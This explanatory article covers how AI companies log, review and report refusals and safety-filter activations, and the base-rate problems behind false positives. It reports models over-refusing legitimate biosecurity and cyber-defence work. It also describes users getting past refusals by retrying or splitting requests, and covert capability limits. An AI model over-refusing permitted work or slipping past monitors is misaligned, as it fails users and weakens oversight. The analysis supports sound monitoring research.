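# Logging and Reporting AI Refusals and Safety-Filter Activations: Useful Signal or Reviewer Overload

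## What is recorded when an AI system refuses or blocks a request?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini decline some requests. A user who asks for instructions for a weapon may get a refusal from the model, a notice that a filter stopped the answer or, after repeated attempts, a closed account. Different pieces of software produce these outcomes. A safety layer is any part of a deployed AI system meant to prevent harm, and an activation is one occasion on which a layer acts, for example by refusing, blocking, warning or flagging. Each activation raises three separate questions about whether to keep a record of it, whether a person should read that record, and whether anyone outside the company should hear about it. The answers depend on what information the activation leaves behind, which varies a good deal between layers and between companies.

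### The path of one request

Suppose a small software firm runs a study assistant on a model it rents from an AI company. The firm's program sends each message to the model through an API (application programming interface) and receives an answer with some fields of data about it. A student asks how a certain piece of malware spreads.

Before the question reaches the model, it may pass through a safety filter, a separate classifier that scores text against categories of harm and can block or flag it. When Google's filter rejects a prompt, the response contains a field called `blockReason`, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. One value of this field usually indicates child sexual abuse material. Another means only that the reason is unspecified, so a firm's records can show that a prompt was blocked but not why. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, returns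 a risk category (hate, sexual, violence or self-harm), one of four severity levels, and a true-or-false field for whether the filter blocked the text.

Anthropic's classifiers can stop the model before it writes anything or partway through its answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer then receives a `stop_reason` of "refusal", usually with a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation. The documented fields don't include a score. The response has HTTP status 200, the code for success, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. Google's *Safety settings* describes a newer version of its interface in which a block makes the whole request fail with an HTTP 400 error and a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" (an attempt to talk the system out of its rules). A firm that used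 both companies' models and counted only errors would log Google's blocks but not these refusals from Anthropic.

If the filter lets the question through, the model itself may decline all or part of it. This is a refusal in the strict sense, although Anthropic also uses the word for its classifiers' blocks. The model learns to refuse in training, and the firm receives the refusal as ordinary text. In an August 2024 forum post, *The refusal in the API is always null*, a developer showed one of OpenAI's smaller models answering a question about how to build a bomb with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The response's `refusal` field was empty, and the field for why the model had stopped writing indicated a normal ending. One old example is weak evidence about OpenAI's current interface, but Anthropic still lists refusals by the model as standard text responses.

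Anyone who wants to count refusals therefore needs a second tool to recognise them. A search for stock apologies is easy to run, but it misses unusual wording and wrongly flags a short story in which a character apologises. Another model can read the whole answer, but someone has to define what counts as a refusal. Asked about the malware, the study assistant might explain in general terms how such programs spread, leave out the code and add a line about the law. Depending on the definition, that could count as a refusal, an answer or a partial answer, so two companies could publish very different refusal rates for the same behaviour.

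The model's answer may then go through an output filter. In a sample response from Google, the filter has removed the text and left a table of ratings. "Dangerous content" has a probability score of 0.95, which Google rates as high, and a severity score of 0.43, which it rates as medium. Hate speech, harassment and sexual content all have low probability ratings. In OpenAI's interface, the equivalent record can be a single value, `content_filter`, in the field for why the model stopped.

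OpenAI also offers a moderation model that scores inputs and outputs but leaves the firm to decide how to act on the results. OpenAI suggests using the model's categories and scores for logging, audit trails and human review queues. It also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. An appropriate refusal can therefore add a second flag to the same request, and a firm that only counts flags will count that refusal as a harmful output.

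Whether these scores are recorded can depend on a setting, and a company can have recording without blocking or the reverse. On Google's cloud platform, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and a filter that is off returns no scores. Google's fixed filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material, stay on. A more restricted setting turns off blocking but still returns the scores. Microsoft also lets customers receive annotations from filters that no longer block anything.

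Two further layers cover more than a single exchange. One is account-level detection, which tracks activity over time. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If a customer organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually past seven days, it cuts off access. To avoid penalising a whole organisation for one user's requests, OpenAI recommends that the organisation attach a safety identifier to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises using a hash of the username or email address, a scrambled version that stays the same from one request to the next. OpenAI can then follow one user's activity without receiving a name. This layer records a history of activity, along with any warnings and restrictions, and so may reveal a pattern in requests that look unremarkable one at a time.

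The other layer applies to agents, models that act through tools by running code, moving files or sending messages. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that checks an agent's reasoning and actions for departures from the user's instructions, such as a destructive change nobody asked for. The monitor can stop the conversation, which returns a distinct error code to the firm, and it can issue an alert with a category and the request's identifiers. Because it runs alongside the agent, an action may already be complete when the flag arrives. A field marking the request as paused by OpenAI confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so the firm has to check its own records to find out whether the agent stopped. OpenAI cautions that a flag does not prove a breach by the user or disobedience by the agent. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky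 conduct* that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own staff's coding agents, in which a model reads each session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people.

### A sample log record

A log is a stored record of an event, whether or not anyone reads it. The record below is an invented example of one made when an output filter blocked an answer from the study assistant.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
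|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Places the event in sequence |
| Request number | 7f31-c2 | Links all activations on one request |
| Model version | study-model 3.2 | Identifies the model that wrote the answer |
| Layer | Output filter, version 8 | Separates filter blocks from refusals and account actions |
| Category | Cyber harm | Gives the rule that the filter applied |
| Score | 0.91 (blocks at 0.80) | Shows how far the text was over the line |
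| Action taken | Blocked; user saw a notice | Separates a block from a silent flag |
| Account identifier | Hash ending 9a4e | Connects events from one user |
| Stored text | None | Shows whether anyone can re-read the exchange |

The filter's version matters because a score is meaningful only for the classifier that produced it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and tells customers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration, so a score of 0.91 from March may not be comparable to the same score from October. Google, by contrast, ties its adjustable filters to the model version and doesn't change them after the model is released.

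A single score also doesn't show whether it measures how likely content is to be unsafe, how severe it is, or both. In Google's example, a filter may score "The robot punched me" as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", while a reader may find the second sentence more severe. The Gemini API blocks on probability alone, whereas Google's cloud platform uses both probability and severity by default. Reviewers can't pick out the rare, severe cases from a log that records only probability.

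The request number helps prevent miscounting, because routing can change the number of activations even when the student's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic lets a firm automatically send a blocked request to another Claude model, and the firm may name up to three fallbacks. If the original model and all three fallbacks decline, one question produces four activations. If a fallback model answers, the response ends normally and only a marker inside it records the block. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send the rest of that conversation straight to the fallback model, so the original model records no new blocks for those turns.

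The stored text is the most useful part of a record for a reviewer. Without it, someone who opens the sample record can see that a classifier gave something a fairly high confidence score but cannot check whether it was right. Some newer filters provide a partial substitute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a piece of content and produces a decision with its reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The reasoning helps with an audit, but it is still the classifier's own description of the text.

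### When the record is wrong

Filter layers sometimes block requests by mistake. A developer's log from May 2025, posted as *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, shows Microsoft's filter rejecting a question in Polish about how banks group borrowers with linked ownership when they measure credit risk. The record rates the text "safe" for hate, sexual content and self-harm but marks it as a jailbreak, with no score to show how close it was to the threshold. The program also attached retrieved documents to its questions, so one of those may have triggered the filter. The entry is for the fifth attempt. If the first four failed in the same way, one apparently harmless question produced five activations.

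Four terms describe errors of this sort:

- A false positive is an activation on a harmless request or action.
- Precision is the share of activations that are correct.
- Recall is the share of dangerous cases on which the layer activates.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is really dangerous.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%. A filter that activates on 8 of those 10 and on 92 harmless requests has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. It activates on fewer than 1% of harmless requests, but harmless requests are so much more common that 92 of its 100 activations are false positives.

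Error rates also differ between categories. When Anthropic blocks a request before any output, it charges the customer in categories where it measures few false positives, including "bio". It does not charge for "cyber", where it acknowledges that legitimate security work can trigger the filter. The same entry in a log's "action taken" field can therefore be much more reliable for one category than for another.

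### From log to external report

An activation can go through four steps. First, the company logs it. The company then turns some logged events into alerts by sending them to a person or a second system for attention. Someone reviews the alert to judge what happened. Finally, the company may make an external report to a regulator, the police, a clearing house or the public. The reporting threshold is the rule for which events it must report. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose a similar sequence of signals, triage (sorting by urgency), human review and an audit trail, though they would watch patterns across a whole system and avoid tracking individual users.

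The AI company sees and can log whatever its own layers produce. The firm that built the product sees the fields the API returns and can log them with the student's real name, if it knows the name. An auditor or regulator sees neither log unless a contract or law gives them access.

OpenAI's agent monitor can alert a customer firm as well as OpenAI, but only if the firm subscribes. OpenAI uses separate subscriptions for API traffic and for staff who work in ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex. Each alert contains only a number, which an authorised program uses to fetch the details. OpenAI states that the alerts do not form a complete audit history.

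Who can review an alert depends on who holds the text. For suspected misuse in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* provides for human review and warnings before OpenAI suspends a single identified user. However, OpenAI has agreed not to keep any content from some customers. For certain models, it can withdraw that option and hold the content in encrypted logs, which it excludes from human review unless the law requires it. Under a system now in early testing, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. The customer is then the only party able to judge whether a flagged user had an innocent purpose, such as homework, but it also has the most to lose from finding misuse.

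Reports sent outside the company usually contain less information than the records made at earlier steps. In rare cases, when OpenAI's system and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager, the company may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. It shares only what the parents need to support the child's safety. Regulators and police likewise receive what the company selects or what the law requires. Recipients generally cannot check that selection, though an auditor with access to the earlier records could.

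A rule that covered "every activation" would include much more than dangerous requests. Anthropic's categories include one for help with building competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict, and one of Google's filters stops answers that recite existing material too closely. The rule could also cover borderline events, such as when OpenAI delays an answer to run an extra check, then continues it if the check passes. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that the notice they see does not by itself mean it has found a violation. Storing a line of data about each such event is a small burden, at least if the text is left out. An alert takes up attention, a review takes a person's time and may expose a private conversation, and an external report passes both burdens to someone else. The dispute is over whether every activation should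 only be logged, or should also lead to an alert, a human review, or a report outside the company.

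## How often do safety layers activate, and how often wrongly?

The size of any log, review queue or reporting duty depends on how often safety layers act. Companies publish few figures, and most cover a single layer that the company measured itself. The published rates range from a few hundredths of a percent to almost half of all traffic.

### Published activation rates

The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, safety filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set it to stop as many attacks as possible, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. For a later version aimed at chemical weapons, they expanded the list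 of harmless topics and reset the thresholds. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

With so few extra refusals, another sample of 5,000 could plausibly have given a rate a third higher or lower. The figure also excludes conversations the model would have declined even without the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues treat the increase as false positives, which is a reasonable approximation if almost nobody in the sample wanted help with chemical weapons. They found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would probably be blocked more often than average.

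In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this shadow deployment, the classifiers scored real requests without affecting the answers. A low-compute probe that reads the model's internal activity checked every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. The combined score flagged 0.05% of queries, so counting every escalation as an activation would give a rate about 110 times higher than counting only the final flags.

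In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the final system refuses about a third less often than the oldest design, which has a rate of 0.073%, and somewhat more often than two intermediate designs, which have rates below 0.04%. They also compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a fall of almost nine-tenths, but the earlier figure came from a sample of conversations and covered only chemical weapons, while the new one counts queries and covers all four weapon types.

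When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the model's safety classifiers had sent requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, based on early data. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). The figure combines correct and mistaken activations, but a practitioner quoted by the trade publication SecurityBrief cited it as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The practitioner added that legitimate security prompts had triggered the filters significantly more often in their own tests.

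Anthropic has since changed these classifiers at least twice. It withdrew the model in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around its cyber safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but the company doesn't say by how much.

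The August change instead reduced fallbacks on biology queries, almost all of which Anthropic had deliberately blocked when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The effect on the overall rate depends on biology's share of all fallbacks, which Anthropic doesn't give. The total would fall by about 43% if biology caused half of them, but by less than 9% if it caused a tenth.

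Users cannot see some interventions, so they cannot count them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after criticism. Anthropic could have logged each of those interventions, but a customer counting visible fallbacks would have missed them.

### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

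OpenAI has also estimated how many users show signs of danger, whether or not a safety layer acted. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 27 October 2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology news site The Decoder put the number at about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap.

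OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. This is a third of its percentage for users, even though the definition for messages is looser, probably because people in distress also send many messages about other things.

The 1.2 million figure is an estimate for autumn 2025 and shouldn't be used as a current count. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as it refined its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changed. It also acknowledged that detecting a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives. Some of those 1.2 million people may not have been at risk, and the estimate may have missed others who were.

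### How testers measure wrongful refusals

To calculate a false-positive rate, someone has to decide which requests were harmless. For an over-refusal test, testers collect prompts they have already judged harmless, often on sensitive subjects, run them through a model and count the refusals. OR-Bench, from 2024, is an early example. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to allow up to five percentage points of additional false positives on OR-Bench.

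The measured refusal rate depends partly on how testers recognise a refusal. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares a keyword search with an independent judge on 160 answers. The judge identified 80 refusals. The search found 46 of them and wrongly flagged one other answer, so it would have reported 47 refusals instead of 80 (97.9% precision, 57.5% recall). It missed answers that declined without a stock phrase, for example by objecting that a request perpetuated a stereotype. The researchers had altered the model's internal activity, sometimes enough to make its answers incoherent, and the search agreed least with the judge in those cases. The gap may be smaller for an unaltered model.

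*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a hand check of 67 answers flagged by a phrase-based filter. Of these, 63 were real refusals, a precision of 94%, and the other four were substantive answers that happened to contain a refusal phrase. Because the check covered only flagged answers, it can't show how many refusals the filter missed.

The treatment of unclear answers can also shift the rate. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labels each answer as compliance, refusal or ambiguous, and the researchers calculate

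benign refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ all answers to harmless prompts.

A reply that only asks for missing information is classed as ambiguous, so it counts toward the total but not as a refusal. If a model refuses 5 of 100 harmless prompts and gives ambiguous replies to another 10, this method gives a refusal rate of 5%. Excluding the ambiguous replies would give 5.6%, and counting them as refusals would give 15%.

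OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra avoided over-refusal on 97.8% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% with Sol to 2.2% with Astra, which OpenAI calls a slight regression, while safe answers to the most severe prompts rose from 94.3% to 99.8%. The prompts came from synthetic data, attack testing and real use. The scores cover only the model's own behaviour, and the monitors around it could still block a user.

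Narrow professional tasks can produce much higher rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a biosecurity test in which models screened 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign items. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the benign items, Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet also refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins, and Opus refused 71. Since the task was to screen for danger, those refusals arguably obstructed protective work too. These rates don't describe ordinary traffic, but a laboratory that relied on Sonnet 5 for this work could face far more refusals than the average user.

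In cybersecurity, whether a refusal is wrong can depend on who is asking. OpenAI tested Astra on defensive tasks under its standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive arrangement for authorised defenders. When the task was to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a security flaw is real, completion rose from 2.4% under the standard safeguards to 92% under Daybreak Blue. The standard safeguards were therefore preventing most of that work, which is a serious over-refusal problem for authorised defenders but may be what OpenAI wants for users it hasn't vetted.

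Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Its cyber classifiers distinguish four kinds of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and Anthropic acknowledges that low-risk dual-use work (work with both harmless and harmful applications) overlaps considerably with the margin. An auditor who judged a block in this area by the company's policy would call it correct, while one who judged it by the likely harm would call it a false positive. The gap between their error rates would grow as the policy became more cautious.

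Evidence from real conversations is harder to get because outsiders rarely have access to them. Both Constitutional Classifiers studies used live traffic, but their headline figures are refusal rates, which aren't based on reviewers judging whether each refusal was right.

### Why the rates can't be compared

| Source | Event | Traffic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Additional refusals, chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
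| Cunningham and colleagues | Flagged queries, four weapon types | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | 0.05% |
| Anthropic | Sessions with a fallback, several subjects | Claude Fable 5, early data, June 2026 | Under 5% |
| OpenAI | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT's weekly users, October 2025 | 0.15% |

Reported block rates can differ greatly just because one is measured per query and another per session. If each query independently has a 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session of 100 queries has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one block (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰). The second and third rows of the table could therefore come from systems that activate equally often on each query. In practice, blocks probably cluster, since a session about security will trigger a cyber classifier more often than a session about recipes.

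Clustering affects user counts even more. If 1,000 users send 100,000 messages in a week and a filter blocks 50, it blocks 0.05% of messages. The share of users with a blocked message is 5% if 50 different people sent those messages, but only 0.1% if one person sent them all.

Companies also count different layers and categories. The 0.05% figure covers one filter system for weapons and leaves out the model's own refusals. According to Anthropic's guide to fallback billing, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both return the stop code "refusal", although its other documentation treats the model's refusals as ordinary text. A firm that follows the guide needs the category field to tell the two apart. Activations can also come from text the user didn't write, because Anthropic's checks on Fable also cover memory, files and web search results.

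A company can largely choose its filter's activation rate by setting the threshold. In several of their tests, for example, Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Raising the threshold makes the filter activate less often, but it may also miss more dangerous requests. A low activation rate is poor evidence of a good filter unless the company also publishes the filter's recall, the share of dangerous requests it catches.

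### From a small percentage to a daily count

A service that handles one billion messages a day would produce 200,000 activations a day at a rate of 0.02%, and 500,000 at 0.05%. If it also logged first-stage escalations, at a rate of 5.5%, it would add 55 million records a day.

Reviewing half a million activations at one minute each would take about 8,300 hours, a full working day for more than 1,000 people. An organisation that received an external report of every activation would have the same amount to review each day.

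Outsiders can't replace these assumptions with real numbers. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 and its two later posts give no false-positive rate, total number of activations or breakdown by category. Anthropic evidently measures some of this, because its billing rule depends on it. As of September 2026, it names biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but the rule doesn't give the rates. OpenAI's October 2025 post gives percentages of users and messages, but not how many of those conversations produced an alert, how many a person reviewed, or how many led to an external report.

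## What can an activation tell a reviewer?

Companies don't publish enough figures for an outsider to work out how often an activation is correct, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI service handles 1 billion messages a day and 1,000 of them are dangerous, a base rate of one in a million. Its safety filter activates on 95% of the dangerous messages and 0.1% of the rest.

| | Filter activates | Filter doesn't activate | Total |
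|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |
| All messages | 1,000,949 | 998,999,051 | 1,000,000,000 |

The precision is 950 ÷ 1,000,949, or about 0.1%. A reviewer who opened activations at random would find about one dangerous message in every 1,054. Reading one day's activations at one minute each would take almost 16,700 hours.

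The assumed error rate is plausible, since Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of real queries in the company's own test. The base rate is a guess, because a company can count only the dangerous messages it finds. But even with 10,000 dangerous messages a day instead of 1,000, they would still make up less than 1% of flagged messages.

### Why most activations are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the precision of the alarms:

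precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary activity that sets off an alarm.

In Axelsson's example the base rate is 2 in 100,000, 20 times the rate in the AI example. A detector that caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce precision only to about 58%. But a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000 would reduce precision to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate because harmless events are so numerous.

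The same holds for the AI filter. Raising its recall from 95% to 100% would increase its precision from 0.095% to 0.1%, while making a tenth as many mistakes on harmless messages would increase it to 0.94%. For half of its activations to be correct, the filter could make a mistake on only about one harmless message in a million. In the university lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) repeats Axelsson's advice to compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. For this filter, an error rate of 0.1% on harmless messages means about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous message.

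An activation still carries some information. The chance that any given message is dangerous is one in a million, but for a message that activates the filter it is about one in 1,000, some 950 times higher. That may justify storing a line of data about the message, but it is weak grounds for having a person read a private conversation, and weaker still for telling the police. The one in 1,000 figure is an average over all activations, so messages with very high scores could be much more likely to be dangerous.

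### What a single activation leaves open

Even a correct activation shows only that a message fell within a forbidden category, not why the person sent it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, where every request served a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. When a reviewer sees only a refusal in the category "cyber", the user's vocabulary may have caused it.

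Chance also affects refusals, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The same request can be refused on one occasion and answered on another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to measure how refusals affect users in two public collections of chatbot logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In one pair of conversations, two users sent the open model Vicuna-13b exactly the same request for a violent gangster's speech, and the model refused one and answered the other. A log of refusals would have contained only one of these identical requests.

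A refusal also doesn't show that the user failed to get help. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) describes a test of several phone-operating AI agents on the same misuse tasks. GPT-5.4 refused 51.3% of the harassment tasks and 41.7% of the fraud tasks. AutoGLM-Phone, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and two other open models refused none in any category. Some agents refused partway through a task, so an agent may already have done part of the work when a refusal is logged.

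Users may not need another company's model to get past a refusal. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied how people revise requests for stories in WildChat. When users re-sent a sensitive prompt after a refusal, the average user got past the refusal about 36% of the time. Users who tried again both in the same conversation and in a new one succeeded in 28% of attempts in a new conversation but only 7% in the same one.

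The log is just as hard to interpret if the user sends nothing more. Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates on 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The users who stopped may have given up or taken the request elsewhere, and the AI company's records look the same in both cases.

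### The refused smear campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who carried on after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, someone whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who later became prime minister. The plan included fake accounts, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending messages for a time.

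At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the plan's six themes and named a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the campaign may well have used another company's image tool. In a separate update, the user claimed that teams in their province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this and doesn't identify which tools, if any, replaced ChatGPT in the planning.

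Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) put the refusal in its headline, but the operation appears to have gone ahead. The refused request would have given an investigator an excellent lead, because it named the target and described the methods about two weeks before the status report. OpenAI doesn't say whether the refusal drew its attention to the account.

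The clearest evidence that the campaign had started came from a request to edit a report, and OpenAI says the user did edit such reports with ChatGPT. If none of those requests triggered a safety layer, a log of activations would have included the abandoned plan but not the operation that followed. A reviewer would have needed the rest of the account's history to find that operation.

A reviewer couldn't have told from either request how much damage the campaign did. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed meme it could find on Pixiv had 108 views. This is a single case that OpenAI chose to publish, so it can't show how often a refusal precedes a real operation.

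### What patterns can add

A second or third activation on the same account can be much more informative than the first. Suppose the billion messages in the running example come from 100 million people who send ten each, and false positives occur at random. About a million people would have at least one false positive that day, about 4,500 would have two or more, and only about 12 would have three or more. A company that alerted reviewers only at the third activation would rarely send them an account flagged purely by chance.

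In practice, however, false positives cluster among people who work on sensitive subjects. A participant in the cyber-defence competition who holds ten conversations, each with a 12.2% chance of a refusal, would have about an 11% chance of three or more refusals, compared with roughly one in 8 million for the random user. Reviewers therefore need context to interpret a count of activations, such as the subject of the account's other requests or the usual count among people in the same line of work.

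The wording of the next message is another possible clue. Kireyev had an AI judge classify 3,046 messages that users sent straight after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% escalated, for example with a threat or an instruction to play a character without rules. Only 6.5% of messages sent after an answer escalated. Rephrasing is weak evidence of intent because it is so common, and a person whom the model refused by mistake has good reason to try again. Escalation is rarer and more distinctive, although Kireyev didn't test whether the people who escalated wanted something dangerous.

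Some retries contain no words. In Kireyev's set of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model answer again, and in a spot check the model often produced what it had just refused. A filter that reads only the user's text would find nothing to flag there, so a reviewer would need to see the order of events.

A company also loses much of the sequence if it examines each conversation separately. When Deshmukh and colleagues matched revised story prompts with their earlier versions, 94.2% of the earlier versions were in a different conversation. Users sent 17% of sensitive prompts again after a refusal, compared with 8% after an answer, and the researchers could count many of these repeats only because they had linked conversations. An account identifier in the log lets a company link them too.

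The same request may also arrive from many accounts. Deshmukh and colleagues found nearly identical prompts from different internet addresses and suggested that either one person was switching networks or many people had copied a prompt from a forum. They treated matching addresses as one user, which is reasonable for a study of writing habits but risky as grounds for closing accounts. On an AI service, a shared prompt could be a new jailbreak, a coordinated operation or a homework question that 200 students pasted in on the same evening. The timing and the accounts' other activity would help a reviewer tell these apart.

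Total counts are useful for monitoring the safety layer, but reviewers can learn very little from them about how many dangerous people are using the service. In the running example, if the number of dangerous messages doubled overnight to 2,000, the filter would produce 950 more activations, an increase of less than 0.1%. Ordinary daily variation would hide it. A 10% rise, or 100,000 extra activations, would almost certainly come from a change in the filter, the model or harmless traffic.

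Model updates are one reason for a jump. In Kireyev's figures, GPT-4 refused in 4.1% of answers from the March 2023 release, 16.3% from November 2023 and 9.3% from January 2024. All three sets contain only conversations whose first prompt a moderation model had scored above a low threshold. The users and dates differ too, so the change isn't due to the model alone. In the largest sets of conversations, the refusal rate tripled during collection while the model version stayed the same, probably because people were asking for different things. An engineer investigating a jump would want to compare the versions on one fixed set of prompts.

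A sudden fall in activations can mean that a filter has stopped working. The example filter produces about 42,000 activations an hour, so an hour with none would be obvious. But reviewers could miss a fault that barely changes the total. If an update made the filter miss every dangerous message but left its mistakes on harmless ones unchanged, the daily total would drop from 1,000,949 to 999,999, and the graph would look normal.

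### What the log of activations leaves out

The log of activations does not include the 50 dangerous messages that the filter misses each day. These make up about one in 20 million of the almost 999 million unflagged messages. A team that read 10,000 unflagged messages at random every day would expect to find one dangerous message in roughly five and a half years. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to read about 60 million messages.

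Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, even a poor detector is nearly always right when it raises no alarm. In the example, 99.999995% of unflagged messages are harmless. If the filter caught nothing, the figure would still be 99.9999%. A company could truthfully publish either number without showing that its filter worked.

A user can also avoid being flagged by splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*).

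The most direct way to measure what a filter misses is to plant test cases, which means sending messages known to be dangerous through the live system and counting the activations. Axelsson defines a detector's recall this way, as the result of testing it on scenarios known to be intrusions. If the filter caught 950 of 1,000 planted messages, the company could put its recall on messages of that kind at 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The faulty update described above would show up at once, because the filter would catch none of the planted messages. A live test can also check whether the log entry appeared and whether an alert reached a person, but the company needs to mark the test cases so that it can remove them from its statistics.

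The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. Axelsson notes that detectors that look for signatures of known intrusions similarly have difficulty with new ones. A filter could catch 95% of the planted messages and far fewer of the real ones, especially if its developers had trained it on examples like the planted ones.

Reports from users and other outsiders don't depend on whether the filter activated. OpenAI's threat report describes a scam in which fake law firms offered to recover money for fraud victims. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, which is an ordinary request. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public alerts about the scheme. OpenAI doesn't say whether the alerts helped it find the accounts, but victims could see the harm even where the text showed little sign of it. But reports are a poor way to estimate how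 much a filter misses, because a person who wanted a dangerous answer and got one has no reason to complain.

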